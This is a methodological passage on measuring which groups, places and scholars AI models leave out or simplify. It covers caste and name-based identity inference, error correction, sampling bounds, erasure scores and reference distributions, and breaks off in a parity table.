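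The last option is to let the community set the categories. In Goa, on India's west coast, Konkani speakers call Brahmins *Bamon* and have a local caste called *Chardo*, which roughly corresponds to the pan-Indian *Kshatriya*. *AmchiBias* (2026) tested language models with pairs of nearly identical sentences, one of them stereotyped. A score of 50% means no preference for the stereotype. The five models scored between 53.5% and 67.3% on caste in English. In Konkani, three models built for Indian languages scored between 43.6% and 51.5%. The paper suggests that the Konkani scores may be lower because the models don't know the Goan terms, rather than because they are less biased. An evaluator who used only pan-Indian names would have had no reason to suspect this.

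Categories that communities define for themselves rarely come with population figures, so there may be nothing to compare a model's output with. Members may also disagree about who belongs, and somebody has to decide whose view counts. An evaluator can combine methods, for instance by using the community's terms in prompts, asking living people how they identify where possible, and using legally defined groups only for population shares.

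### When a broad label stands in for a community

Many tests use none of these four methods and take whatever label is available. *Whose Name Comes Up?* (Espín-Noboa and Méndez, 2026), an audit of scholar recommendations, infers whether physicists would be perceived as Asian, Black, Hispanic or White, which are US categories. A Brahmin physicist and a Dalit physicist from Chennai would both count as Asian, so a model could replace every Dalit on its lists with a Brahmin without changing its score.

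Country labels lose the same kind of information. All 7,200 stories in the GPT-4 Turbo study are set in India, so a count by country would show India as perfectly represented, even though General castes were heavily over-represented in some of the stories. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh and generated from the basic prompts, these castes appeared at a rate 54 percentage points above their share of the population. *TALES* similarly objects to comparing "western" with "non-western" cultures, because this treats everyone in the second group as alike.

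The use of cities is easier to defend. Qadri and colleagues chose them for their travel test because countries record ethnicity in different ways, if at all, whereas a list of cities works everywhere. But the only city the models recommended in Australia and New Zealand was Sydney, and recommending Sydney doesn't show whether a model would mention Aboriginal or Māori art. Paris accounted for 94% of the mentions of Western Europe despite having less than 10% of its population. City counts can therefore establish that a region is missing, but they are much weaker evidence that a region's people are represented.

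### Guessing identity from names

Publication records contain names but rarely gender or ethnicity, so evaluators often use software to guess them. The software looks up a name in reference data, such as American birth records, and finds what share of the people with that name belong to each group. If 77% of the Leslies in the data are women, a new Leslie has a 77% chance of being a woman. Many researchers then label every Leslie a woman, which is wrong for the other 23%.

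The reference data also has to match the country and period of the people being studied. Andrea is usually a woman's name in the United States and a man's in Italy. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* points out that some names have also changed gender over time, which matters when a test concerns credit for older work.

Lockhart and colleagues measured how often such software is wrong by comparing its guesses with what authors said about themselves. The most popular gender tool, genderize.io, mislabelled 4.6% of people overall, but it was wrong 3.5 times as often for women as for men. It mislabelled 57% of transgender people and every non-binary person, since "man" and "woman" are the only labels it offers. Among Chinese scholars, it mislabelled 43% of the women and 13% of the men.

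More data won't fix all of this. Two Mandarin names, one masculine and one feminine, both become "Wei Zhang" in the Latin alphabet, so the difference between them is lost before the software processes them.

Error rates were higher for race and ethnicity. The best tool was wrong for 14% of people, even though Lockhart and colleagues counted partly correct guesses as correct. It misclassified fewer than 10% of White, Chinese, Vietnamese and Korean scholars, but between 55% and 80% of those who were Black, Filipino, or Middle Eastern or North African. Black and White Americans share many names because of slavery, so a name often gives the software little information about which group a person belongs to. Accuracy also varied with class. Black scholars with a parent who had a PhD were more likely to be classified correctly than those whose parents had not attended college, while the reverse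 was true among Indian scholars.

Keeping only the names that the software is confident about is a common precaution, but it can make the result worse. *Performance of name-to-gender inference* compared three tools and found that confidence thresholds reduce mistakes among the remaining names but discard a disproportionate number of people from Asian countries. *Avoiding bias when inferring race using name-based approaches* found that thresholds undercount Black authors in the United States. It also cites an earlier attempt to identify the race of inventors from patents, which found too few Black inventors and too many White ones. A test of whether AI omits Black inventors could therefore leave some of them out of its own sample.

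Adding up the probabilities is usually better for totals. Ten Leslies then count as 7.7 women and 2.3 men, which is about right if the reference data fits, even though the software can't identify which Leslies are women.

Guessing identity from a name is the right measurement only when the question is about how the name looks, as when an evaluator suspects that a model drops people because their names *look* East Asian. Lockhart and colleagues recommend name-based methods for questions of this kind, and recommend against them when the question is about people's own identities. They also say that it is sometimes right not to infer identity at all, which seems clearly correct for a test of whether transgender scholars get credit. *Stop! In the Name of Flaws* (2024) supports this with its authors' own experience, since three of them are trans and expect popular tools to fail on their names.

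### Correcting for wrong guesses

Two numbers describe a tool's errors. *Sensitivity* is the share of a group's members that the tool recognises, and *specificity* is the share of everyone else that it leaves out of the group. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, and a group makes up 20% of a field but only 10% of the people a model names.

In the field, the tool finds 80% of the group's members (0.80 × 0.20 = 0.16) and wrongly adds 5% of everyone else (0.05 × 0.80 = 0.04). The measured share is 20%, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. They don't cancel in the output, where the group's true share is 10% but the measured share is 12.5% (0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 0.125). The ratio of output to field therefore looks like 0.625 when it is really 0.50. Checking the tool against the field's known total would not have revealed any problem.

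Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction in 1978, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives by rearranging the calculation above:

true share = (measured share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives (0.125 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 ÷ 0.75 = 0.10 for the output and 0.15 ÷ 0.75 = 0.20 for the field, so the ratio is again 0.50.

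The errors multiply the gap between the two shares by the divisor, 0.75, which here shrinks it from 10 points to 7.5. This requires sensitivity and specificity to be the same in the generated sample and in the archive it is compared with, as *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) states in applying the same algebra to AI-generated drug candidates.

That condition will often fail for names. For example, a tool might be used to identify Black physicists both in the field, which has members all over the world, and in the output of a model that mostly names Americans. Because Black and White Americans share many surnames, the tool will wrongly label people as Black more often in the output than in the field. The table shows the result when an evaluator measures error rates only in the field and uses them to correct both sets of figures. The true ratio is 0.50 in every row.

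| Error rates in the output | Measured share of output | "Corrected" share | Ratio to the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in the field | 12.5% | 10% | 0.50 |
| Specificity 0.85 instead of 0.95 | 21.5% | 22% | 1.10 |
| Sensitivity 0.60 instead of 0.80 | 10.5% | 7.3% | 0.37 |

In the second row, a group that the model names half as often as it should appears to be over-represented. Evaluators can correct this by checking a sample of names from the output and another from the field, and measuring the error rates in each separately. Lockhart and colleagues add that error rates can also differ within a group. They criticise one published correction for assuming that software misclassifies all Black authors at the same rate, when the rate varies with their parents' education.

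Separate samples have to be large. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) studied an automatic scorer of chatbot answers rather than names, but the same arithmetic applies. The scorer did well overall, at 0.916 on a common accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% across six kinds of prompt. With only 48 answers per kind, chance could explain the differences. In one comparison, correcting each side separately changed a measured gap of 11.3 points to 3.2, with a 95% confidence interval from −14.6 to +19.7, too wide to show which side was higher. Having a second AI model label the same answers directly gave a gap of 7.0 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8.

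This suggests a way to test credit that takes less work. A model asked the same question hundreds of times tends to name the same people, so there may be few enough of them for the evaluator to look up how each describes themselves in public. The evaluator then needs the correction only for the field as a whole.

Rare groups are the hardest case, because even with a tiny false-positive rate, false positives can outnumber real members. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) shows this for harmful posts: when the true share is 0.1%, a tool that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest reports a share nearly double the true one.

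### Overlapping identities and small groups

Separate figures for women and for Chinese people would hide the 43% error rate for Chinese women. They can hide gaps in credit too. A model might name women at a fair rate by naming upper-caste women, and Dalits at a fair rate by naming Dalit men, while never naming a Dalit woman.

Testing whether a model under-represents people who belong to two marginalised groups requires far more data than most tests have. Suppose that 30% of a field are women and 5% are Dalit, and that the two are unrelated, so 1.5% are Dalit women. If a model named people in proportion to their share of the field, a list of 100 names would still include no Dalit women 22% of the time (0.985¹⁰⁰). To have an 80% chance of detecting that a model had halved their share, an evaluator would need about 1,700 names. Those names would also have to be independent draws, but asking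 a model the same question 1,700 times mostly returns the same famous people.

This problem arose in the GPT-4 Turbo study with the Scheduled Tribes, who are about 1% of the population of Uttar Pradesh. Seth and colleagues collected 100 stories for each prompt and found no statistically significant shortfall of tribal characters in that state's basic birth stories. But if each story had a 1% chance of featuring a tribal character, matching the population, all 100 stories would leave them out 37% of the time, so the test could not have detected complete omission.

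Merging small groups simplifies the statistics but makes the findings harder to interpret. The same study combined every religion except Hinduism and Islam into "other". In Odisha, prompts that asked for more varied stories increased that category, and the researchers had to read the stories to find that many of the additions were tribal rituals. *FairI Tales* found that models favour Jains and Buddhists, so counting them together with tribal rituals could conceal that models treat the groups in opposite ways. For very small groups, it is often better to report the count with a wide interval, read every output that mentions the group, and make no claim about rates.

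### The risk of labelling people

An evaluator measuring who is missing may end up with a list of named people and their caste, religion or sexuality. In India, such a list could harm the people on it. A student at the Indian Institute of Technology in Mumbai told DW that caste is often visible in surnames and that upper-caste classmates make casteist remarks. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that no AI system deployed in India has performance figures by caste, but that collecting people's caste to produce them carries a risk of misuse.

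A wrong label can expose someone to the same treatment as a correct one, and the person has no opportunity to object, so a guess is not safer than a fact just because it might be wrong.

Singh and colleagues replaced the names in their published study with codes such as "UC1", because the names were real and people could use them against lower-caste individuals. The codes protect people, but they also prevent anyone outside the team from checking whether a name belonged in its category. Lockhart and colleagues left out any combination of identities with fewer than ten people, which may not be enough on its own. If a table lists 40 women in total but only 37 across the groups it shows, readers can work out that the hidden group has three members, and in a small department they may know who those are. Evaluators can publish only totals, store the labels separately from the outputs, and delete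 the labels after the analysis. A group's members should decide whether they want this sort of visibility at all.

### Fixed or local categories

Local categories make each test more accurate but make the tests harder to compare with each other. Espín-Noboa and Méndez could rank 22 models because they sorted everyone in the same way. A developer checking whether this year's model is better than last year's needs consistent categories, and so does a regulator comparing companies. Fixed categories also make it harder for an evaluator to keep redrawing groups until a gap appears or disappears.

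Fixed categories make results comparable, but that is of little use if the harm being studied occurs within a category. For example, the category "Asian" will produce comparable numbers for all 22 models, but none of those numbers will measure differences by caste.

On balance, the best approach is to record people in the narrowest category that is locally meaningful and safe to collect, and to publish the rules for combining those categories into broader ones. An evaluator in Goa who records *Bamon* can later count the same people as Brahmin for a comparison across India, and as Asian for a global one, but nobody can recover the narrower categories from a record of "Asian" alone. For groups that are too small or too exposed to label safely, the evaluator may have to use the broad category, and should then make no claim about the communities within it.

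## Measuring who and what is left out of generated text and images

After choosing the groups, an evaluator chooses a realistic task, writes and rewords the prompts, samples the model repeatedly, codes the outputs, chooses a reference distribution, and calculates the gap and its uncertainty. *Coding* means sorting outputs into categories, such as the region of a recommended city. The reference distribution is the set of group shares that the evaluator compares the output against.

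### Choosing a task and wording the prompts

The task should be one people use the system for, because an omission there can affect somebody. Qadri and colleagues asked for travel advice, which technology companies were already promoting as a use for language models. Writing fiction is another good task to test. In *Fabula* (2026), a study of an AI writing tool, professional writers reported that characters they had deliberately left undescribed tended to come out white. One writer said the model leaned towards making the character "a 40 something white male". These are the writers' impressions, so it would be worth counting how often this happens.

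Recommendation tests can let the model answer freely or give it a list to choose from. *Invisible to the Machine* (2026), an audit of AI recommendations for restaurants, cafes and bars, uses open questions because the order of a supplied list can sway the answer. A list is still useful as a second test. *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities* (2026), a study of five models and five cities, reports that supplying real venues eliminated invented ones, but models still left out venues in some neighbourhoods. Missing information about those venues therefore can't fully explain why models leave them out.

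Small changes in a prompt's wording can reverse a result. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, Balestri (2026) generated 3,200 images with OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 and Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, using four prompts that sound interchangeable. GPT Image drew men in 99.2% of its pictures of "a human being", 92.0% for "an individual", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". Depending on the wording, an evaluator who tried only one prompt could have reported that the system leaves out women almost completely or that it favours them.

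Schwöbel, Golebiowski and colleagues (2023), in *Geographical Erasure in Language Generation*, tested the effect of wording on a larger scale. They measured the probability that language models assign to each country's name as the continuation of phrases like "I live in". They had ChatGPT reword a starting sentence and removed the irrelevant results, which left 16 versions. They then changed the subject of each version ("She lives in", "You live in") to produce a total of 955 prompts. With every wording, the model they examined most closely under-predicted some countries, but the amount varied by wording.

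An evaluator can combine results from different wordings of a prompt by averaging either the outputs or their gaps from the expected shares, and the two methods can give very different results. Suppose two groups should each get half of the output, but one wording gives them 90% and 10% while another gives them 10% and 90%. The average output is an even split, but the average gap is 40 points. Averaging the outputs suits a claim about everything the model produces, while averaging the gaps suits a claim about what one user sees, since that user types only one of the wordings. Averaging across models is harder to justify. Gemini drew men in 6.3% of its images, and pooling it with GPT Image gives 38.5% men, which describes neither system.

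Prompts should also vary in how specific they are. *AI's Blind Spots* (2025) found that open image generators can tell many places apart when a prompt names them, but produce a narrow stereotype when the prompt names only the country, so a test that named a town in every prompt would have missed the stereotype.

### Sampling, and what a zero can establish

Models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer is weak evidence of what a model usually does. Qadri and colleagues asked PaLM 2, a model Google released in 2023, about seven interests in four settings, such as an educational tutor and a plain question. They collected ten answers for each of the 28 combinations, at a temperature of 0.7. Eight regions of the world never appeared in the 280 answers.

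The model might still name them occasionally. If the answers were independent, the reasoning used earlier for the lists of women researchers gives a 95% upper bound of about 1.1% on the chance that an answer names a given region (0.989²⁸⁰ ≈ 0.05). Dividing three by the number of samples gives nearly the same bound. The bound also applies to the eight regions combined, because no answer named a city in any of them. About 15% of the world's people live in these regions, so the model names them far less often than their share of the population would predict.

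Independence is a strong assumption, though. Ten answers to one prompt are a fair sample of how the model responds to that prompt, but they are much weaker evidence of how it responds to travel questions that nobody asked. If the ten answers to each prompt always agreed, the 280 would count as only 28 independent answers, and the upper bound would rise to about 10%.

For cases in between, survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides the number of samples by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per prompt and ρ measures how strongly those answers agree, from 0 to 1. With *m* = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 280 answers count as about 51 independent ones, and the bound is 5.7%. Even 10% is below the regions' share of world population, but the 28 combinations reuse only seven questions, so the evidence about other questions is weaker than the total suggests. An evaluator who wants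 a tighter bound should usually write more prompts rather than take more samples of each.

The account used for testing can also change the output. *Insidious by Design* (2026) examined how chatbots completed stories about people with African, Afrikaans and English names. ChatGPT placed a character called Sioux McKenna in a New York apartment overlooking Central Park. When the real Sioux McKenna logged in and gave it the same prompt, the character became a higher education researcher in Makhanda, South Africa. Evaluators should therefore start each sample in a new session with no stored history, and record the model version, date and settings.

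### Coding the outputs

City names are fairly easy to code. Qadri and colleagues extracted them with software and then checked every answer themselves.

People in generated images are harder to measure because they have no identity to look up and must be classified by appearance. Balestri's automated face analysis classified 96.4% of the images as white. It found no Black or Asian people in 1,600 Gemini images, and 38 Black and six Asian people in 1,600 from GPT Image. If the software is right, the upper bound on the share of Black people in Gemini's output for these four prompts is about 0.2%.

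Balestri's measurements of skin tone give some reason for caution. On the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest), Gemini's images of "a person" averaged 5.1, compared with 3.5 for GPT Image. Balestri points out that makeup and lighting affect these measurements. But the software may also have labelled some people as white whom human viewers would not, and a zero from software that misses members of a group is weaker evidence than a zero from careful human coders. Having people code a few hundred of the images would show how much this matters, but is unlikely to overturn the result for GPT Image, since about 90% of its images fell into the two lightest categories of another skin scale.

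### A score for omission

Schwöbel and colleagues turned under-prediction into a score. For each prompt, they took the probability that a model gave to each of 127 countries and rescaled these probabilities to sum to one. They added together alternative names, such as "UK" and "United Kingdom". They then compared each country's probability, *p*, with its share of the English speakers in those countries, *p*_true. The *erasure set* contains every country for which

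*p*_true ÷ *p* > *r*

where *r* is a threshold that the evaluator chooses. The erasure score adds up, over the countries in that set only,

*p*_true × ln(*p*_true ÷ *p*).

The same calculation works for other groups. For example, suppose a country has three language communities and an evaluator asks a model to recommend novelists from that country.

| Community | True share (population) | Model's share | True ÷ model |
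|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.2 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.05 | 4.0 |

At *r* = 3, only community C is in the erasure set, so the score is 0.20 × ln 4 = 0.28. Using a ratio makes the score sensitive to the omission of small groups, which would barely change a difference in percentage points. Multiplying by the true share gives more weight to omissions that affect more people. Summing the same expression over all three communities gives 0.16, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are.

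The score depends heavily on the threshold. At *r* = 5, the erasure set is empty and the score is zero, although community C still gets only a quarter of its share. Schwöbel and colleagues chose 3 for mathematical convenience, because it made their score close to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, rather than as a judgement about harm. They mention that a US guideline on employment discrimination would imply a threshold of 1.25. It is sensible to report the score at several thresholds.

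The ten models tested came from the GPT-2, GPT-Neo and LLaMA families, which are now out of date. At *r* = 3, 105 of the 127 countries were not in the erasure set for any model, while Eswatini, Madagascar, Nigeria, Pakistan and Uganda were in it for all ten. GPT-2 assigned "I live in Canada" nine times the probability of "I live in Pakistan", although Pakistan has almost four times as many English speakers. Larger models did little better than smaller ones.

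Some of the under-prediction may come from how models split words into pieces. A model often splits a name such as "Uganda" into "U", "g" and "anda" and multiplies the probabilities of the pieces, so longer names tend to get lower totals. This effect is a real property of the model, but it is different from having less information about a place or giving it less weight.

Schwöbel and colleagues also trained GPT-2 to reduce the score directly. This worked well, and the model became only about 5% worse on a standard measure of how well it predicts ordinary text. However, a model that names countries at the right frequencies after "I live in" may not describe Uganda any better, so training on the score makes it less useful as a test.

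Schwöbel and colleagues read probabilities directly from the model, but evaluators of commercial chatbots usually have only the outputs and must estimate them from counts. If a group is never mentioned, its estimated *p* is 0 and the logarithm is infinite. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (2026) avoids this by adding 0.5 to each count before comparing regions, but the result then depends on the sample size. Zero mentions against 40 gives ln(40.5 ÷ 0.5) = 4.4, while zero against 400 gives 6.7, even though the model may have behaved identically. Evaluators should always report the raw counts alongside a figure like this.

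The other problem is sampling error. If the model names writers from community C in 5 of 100 independent answers, the 95% confidence interval for its share runs from 1.6% to 11.3%. The ratio of true share to model share could be anywhere from 1.8 to 12, so the evaluator can't tell whether it exceeds 3. With 50 mentions in 1,000 answers, the ratio lies between 3.1 and 5.4, which supports the conclusion that it exceeds 3. If each prompt produces several answers, the evaluator should calculate the interval by repeatedly resampling whole prompts with all their answers, because resampling individual answers makes the interval too narrow.

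### How the reference distribution changes the verdict

Liu and colleagues see no clear reason to compare country names with shares of English speakers, and mention the countries where a model's users live as another possible basis for comparison. They also point out that the test may measure the erasure of English speakers in Pakistan rather than of Pakistan itself.

Schwöbel and colleagues based each country's reference share on its number of English speakers because their models were trained on English text. This is reasonable for predicting who would write "I live in" in English, but less so as a standard of fairness. A country with few English speakers gets a tiny reference share, so a model can omit it almost entirely without penalty. The test excludes countries without figures for English speakers, and most of these are in central Africa.

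The novelist example, again with invented figures, shows how much the result depends on the choice of reference distribution. The same model output gives four different results when only the reference distribution changes.

| Reference distribution | Shares of A, B and C | Community C: reference ÷ model | Score at *r* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 50%, 30%, 20% | 4.0 | 0.28 |
| Equal shares | 33% each | 6.7 | 0.63 |
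| The system's users | 80%, 16%, 4% | 0.8 | 0 |
| Novels already published | 68%, 26%, 6% | 1.2 | 0 |

Community C is badly under-represented, slightly under-represented or slightly over-represented, depending on the row.

Population share is easiest to defend as a benchmark when the output depicts people, as in a picture of "a person" from a given country. It is less suitable when the output covers people's work, because groups may write different numbers of novels for reasons unrelated to injustice. Equal shares suit a small number of comparable groups. With 127 countries, a list of novelists would have to mention Eswatini as often as India, which few people would want.

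Each group's share of a system's users helps predict what the current audience expects, but a group may use a system less because its output leaves that group out. Outside evaluators also rarely have data on who the users are. The user population is therefore the weakest of the four choices for a test of erasure, even though it is the alternative that Liu and colleagues mention.

It makes sense to compare a model's recommendations with the work that exists, and sometimes an evaluator can count all of that work. *Invisible to the Machine* compares AI recommendations with a complete census of venues in the market, although the study's funder has a commercial interest in the subject. Most creative work has no such census, and the available records often leave out the same people the model does.

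How the evaluator uses the count also matters. Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Where Should I Study?*, asked three small open models to recommend universities to imaginary students of 40 nationalities. Between 52% and 80% of the recommendations were for universities in the United States and the United Kingdom. The researchers used 1,503 universities from an international ranking as a reference. One part of their score takes the share of a country's universities that the model recommended at least once, divides it by the country's share of all 1,503, and caps the result at 1.

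This threshold is very easy to meet. For a country with 30 ranked universities, a single recommendation gives 1/30 = 3.3%, which exceeds the country's 2.0% share of the list. One mention among more than 25,000 recommendations would therefore earn the maximum for this part of the score. Comparing each country's share of the recommendations with its share of the list would have avoided the problem.

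Using two reference distributions is often more informative than arguing for one. In the novelist example, community C has 20% of the people, 6% of the published novels and 5% of the recommendations. The fourfold shortfall is the product of a factor of 3.3 that existed before the model (20 ÷ 6) and a factor of 1.2 that the model added (6 ÷ 5). A publisher or a funder of translations could do more about the larger factor than the model's developer could, though the developer might still decide to compensate for it.

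Schwöbel and colleagues found something similar in real data. GPT-NeoX scored 0.46 against English-speaking populations but only 0.08 against the frequency of country names in its training data, so the model mostly reproduced an imbalance already in that data. Whether this excuses the model depends on what people expect of it. The evaluator should choose the reference distributions before seeing the results, since a developer or a critic could otherwise pick whichever one gives the result they want.

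### Measuring simplification

To detect simplification, evaluators need to measure *how* outputs portray a group. Qadri and colleagues did this with their 2,500 city descriptions, which they generated in 2022 with PaLM, the predecessor of PaLM 2, using five prompts per city and ten samples per prompt. Three crowdworkers rated each description, and a theme counted if at least two of them marked it.

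Raters marked the culture theme in 21.4% of descriptions of African cities and the economy theme in 20.0%. Even that low figure for culture is inflated, because one of the five prompts asked directly about the city's culture. That prompt produced a fifth of the descriptions, so if the raters marked culture in nearly all of those, they must have marked it in very few of the others.

The raters were 11 contractors in India, and Qadri and colleagues acknowledge that they may have lacked the knowledge to judge descriptions of so many places. Qadri and colleagues also don't state how often a description of Lagos should mention culture. Liu and colleagues inferred that the better alternative was for descriptions of all cities to mention culture the same amount. That seems reasonable here, since the prompts were identical and every large city has a cultural life to describe.

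Another approach is to measure how much portrayals of a group vary. Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Identities*, studied *synthetic personas*, invented people whom researchers and designers sometimes use in place of real respondents. They asked 126 Americans six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself", and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer them as people with matching characteristics. They used four versions of the prompt, ranging in detail from race alone to a full profile, and generated 1,512 personas in total.

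Narayanan Venkit and colleagues identified each group's distinctive words by comparing how often a word appeared in that group's personas and in White personas, adjusting for how common the word is overall. The method comes from *Marked Personas* (Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky, 2023), which found more racial stereotypes in portrayals by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 than in ones written by people. In the newer study, the distinctive words included "resilience" and "jazz" for Black personas, "abuela" and "salsa" for Hispanic personas, and "hiking" and "husband" for White personas. Testing thousands of words will produce some differences by chance, but these fit a pattern too well for chance to be a good explanation.

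They also converted each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured the average distance between answers within a group. A greater distance means more varied answers. The table gives the results for prompts that specified only race.

| Group | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 |
| African American or Black | 1.388 | 1.878 |
| Hispanic or Latino | 1.190 | 1.974 |
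| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 1.101 | 1.905 |

The formula in the paper can't produce an average much above 1 for groups of this size, so the scores are probably on a doubled scale. This wouldn't affect the order of the groups.

The comparison between models and people is less fair than it seems. The models got the same short prompt for everyone of a given race, which was bound to make their answers more alike, and the prompt mentioned race while the survey questions did not. Cheng and colleagues controlled for this better by giving people and models the same prompts. The comparison between racial groups is more convincing, because the White personas also came from a prompt that specified only race and still varied much more than the others, but it covers only American racial categories.

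Generating personas is a realistic task to test because researchers already use them, often without checking whom they represent. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a review of 63 studies that used personas, only 35% of which reported anything about representativeness.

For images, Basu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *GeoDiv*, measured variety without a reference distribution. They generated 160,000 pictures of ten everyday things, such as houses, cars and cooking pots, in 16 countries with four open models. An AI model then answered questions about each picture, for example about the material of a wall or the type of road. The score for a question is

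(e^*H* − 1) ÷ (*K* − 1)

where *K* is the number of possible answers and *H* is the *entropy*, a measure of how evenly the pictures are spread over them. The term e^*H* can be read as the effective number of answers. If there are four possible wall materials and the pictures show two of them equally often, that number is 2 and the score is (2 − 1) ÷ (4 − 1) = 0.33.

Stone walls appeared on 99% of the Egyptian houses generated by one model, Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across the models, 77% of generated cars in Nigeria appeared with a dirt or gravel road, while 85% of those in the United States appeared with a paved one. Pictures of India, Nigeria and Colombia looked consistently poorer and more worn than those of the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan.

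This score measures diversity, not parity, so a low value isn't necessarily a fault. The same model put brick walls on 88% of British houses, which may be close to the real share. Basu and colleagues decided that ideal pictures would show the full range of living conditions rather than prosperity. That is the better choice for detecting simplification, because a model that made every Nigerian street look luxurious would also leave out most of the country.

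The researchers compared the AI model's answers about objects and backgrounds with those of crowdworkers, and the model agreed with the majority 86% of the time. Its wealth ratings also correlated well with those of people from the countries shown (0.76, where 1 is a perfect correlation). However, the researchers could not find enough participants from Nigeria or Turkey, so nobody from Nigeria checked the ratings behind one of the study's most striking results.

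### Results from newer models

Most newer tests find the same kinds of patterns as older tests, but they use different prompts and categories, so they can't show whether the gaps have shrunk. *Scaling Cultural Resources for Improving Generative Models* (2025) compared outputs from Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o with a large collection of cultural knowledge on subjects such as festivals, sports and landmarks. Both models under-represented most countries and mentioned the United States far more than any other. Neither was better overall, since each did well on different countries and subjects.

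Simplification has also persisted. *Which India Survives Translation?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which GPT-4o-mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. In nearly all of them, the main character reconnects with a small community and resolves a minor conflict peacefully. This differs from the single story about Africa because every nationality got the same plot. It still amounts to erasure for traditions whose stories are structured differently, if leaving those traditions out repeats an existing injustice.

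In *TALES*, a study of AI-written stories about India, 108 annotators judged 540 stories in their own languages and found at least one cultural misrepresentation in 88% of them. When the researchers turned the errors into quiz questions, the models often answered correctly. A quiz would therefore have missed most of the problem, which is a strong reason to test models on the task itself.

Earlier studies found that image generators mostly drew men, but Balestri's images suggest that one system, Gemini, now mostly draws women, who made up 93.7% of the people in its images. Balestri thinks the developer may have over-corrected, though the study has no evidence from inside the company. Both systems still favoured white people. These were the latest versions on 28 January 2026, and a developer can change such defaults with any update, so the figures may already be out of date.

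Qadri and colleagues' test of travel advice would be easy to repeat, since it would take only 280 requests to a current model. Adding new wordings would show whether the eight missing regions now appear for more than a handful of prompts.

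## Measuring which scholars and papers a model names

Scholarship is a convenient field to test for missing credit because databases already record who wrote what and how often other people cited it. Evaluators use two designs. In an *audit*, they ask a model for scholars or papers and compare its answers with publication records. In a *controlled test*, they give the model a set of papers, change only the authors' names, and see whether its choices change. An audit can show that a group is missing from ordinary answers, but it rarely shows why. Evaluators can use a controlled test to establish that names affect a model's choices, although this doesn't measure how often models leave people unnamed in practice.

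### Asking models for experts

In *Whose Name Comes Up? Auditing LLM-Based Scholar Recommendations*, Barolo, Valentin and colleagues (2025) asked six open models to recommend physicists. They used five kinds of request: the most influential physicists (the top five or the top 100), experts in a subfield, people active in a given decade, early-career or senior researchers, and "statistical twins", whose careers resemble that of a named scholar. The team sent each request three times a day for about a month. They checked the answers against the publication records of the American Physical Society (APS), which go back to 1893, and against OpenAlex, an open index of scholarly work.

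People with Asian names are the largest ethnic group among APS authors, but every model under-represented them and over-represented people with White names. Physicists based in the United States make up 30% of APS authors but received more than half of the recommendations in every task. The models also favoured senior and highly productive researchers, and about half of the people one model named were Nobel laureates. Four of the six models named only men when asked for the top five physicists.

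The overall gender results are harder to interpret because most models over-represented men but also slightly over-represented women. This is possible because the software that guessed gender from names had further categories for names it could not classify as male or female, and people with gender-neutral names were under-represented. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a field's records are 60% men, 12% women and 28% people with unclear names, and that a model's list is 75%, 15% and 10%. Women's share is higher in the list, but both the list and the records have five men for every woman. The shares of men and women are higher only because the share of people with unclear names is smaller. Many of those names are likely to be East Asian, so this result may partly be the under-representation of Asian scholars measured a second time.

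Espín-Noboa and Méndez turned the same five tasks into a benchmark called LLMScholarBench. They sent the requests to 22 models twice a day for 31 days, from 19 December 2025, which gave at least 62 queries for each setting. They repeated the requests partly to measure how much a model's list changes. To do this, they divided the number of names that two successive lists share by the number of different names across both lists. Two lists of 20 that share 15 names contain 25 different people, so they score 15 ÷ 25 = 0.6.

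Stability matters for credit because a model could name the same three women in all 62 lists. Each list might then match women's share of the field while every other woman in the field went unnamed. Counting the different women named across all the lists would reveal this. Raising the temperature is no remedy, since in the benchmark it changed the names but left the mix of groups almost the same.

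In a third type of audit, researchers ask a model about one person at a time. *Unequal Scientific Recognition in the Age of LLMs* (Liu, Elekes and colleagues, 2025) used a dataset of 100,000 physicists to test whether GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro recognised scientists. Recognition was uneven and closely followed scholarly impact. Used alongside requests for lists, this approach helps show whether a model lacks information about people or has it but doesn't name them. If a model can describe a woman's research accurately but never lists her, adding more text about her to the training data is unlikely to fully solve the problem.

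### Scoring a list for parity and diversity

LLMScholarBench scores each list in two ways. Write *p* for a group's share of the real people a model names, *q* for its share of the reference distribution, here all APS authors, and *G* for the number of groups. Then

parity = 1 − ½ × (the sum over all groups of |*p* − *q*|)

diversity = −(the sum over all groups of *p* × ln *p*) ÷ ln *G*

Both scores run from 0 to 1. Parity is highest when the list has the same mix of groups as the field, and diversity is highest when every group has an equal share of the list, whatever its share of the field. The table applies both formulas to a list of 20 people in a field that is 15% women, using two gender categories for simplicity.

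| Women in a list of 20 | Parity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.61 |
| 6 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.15 | 0 |

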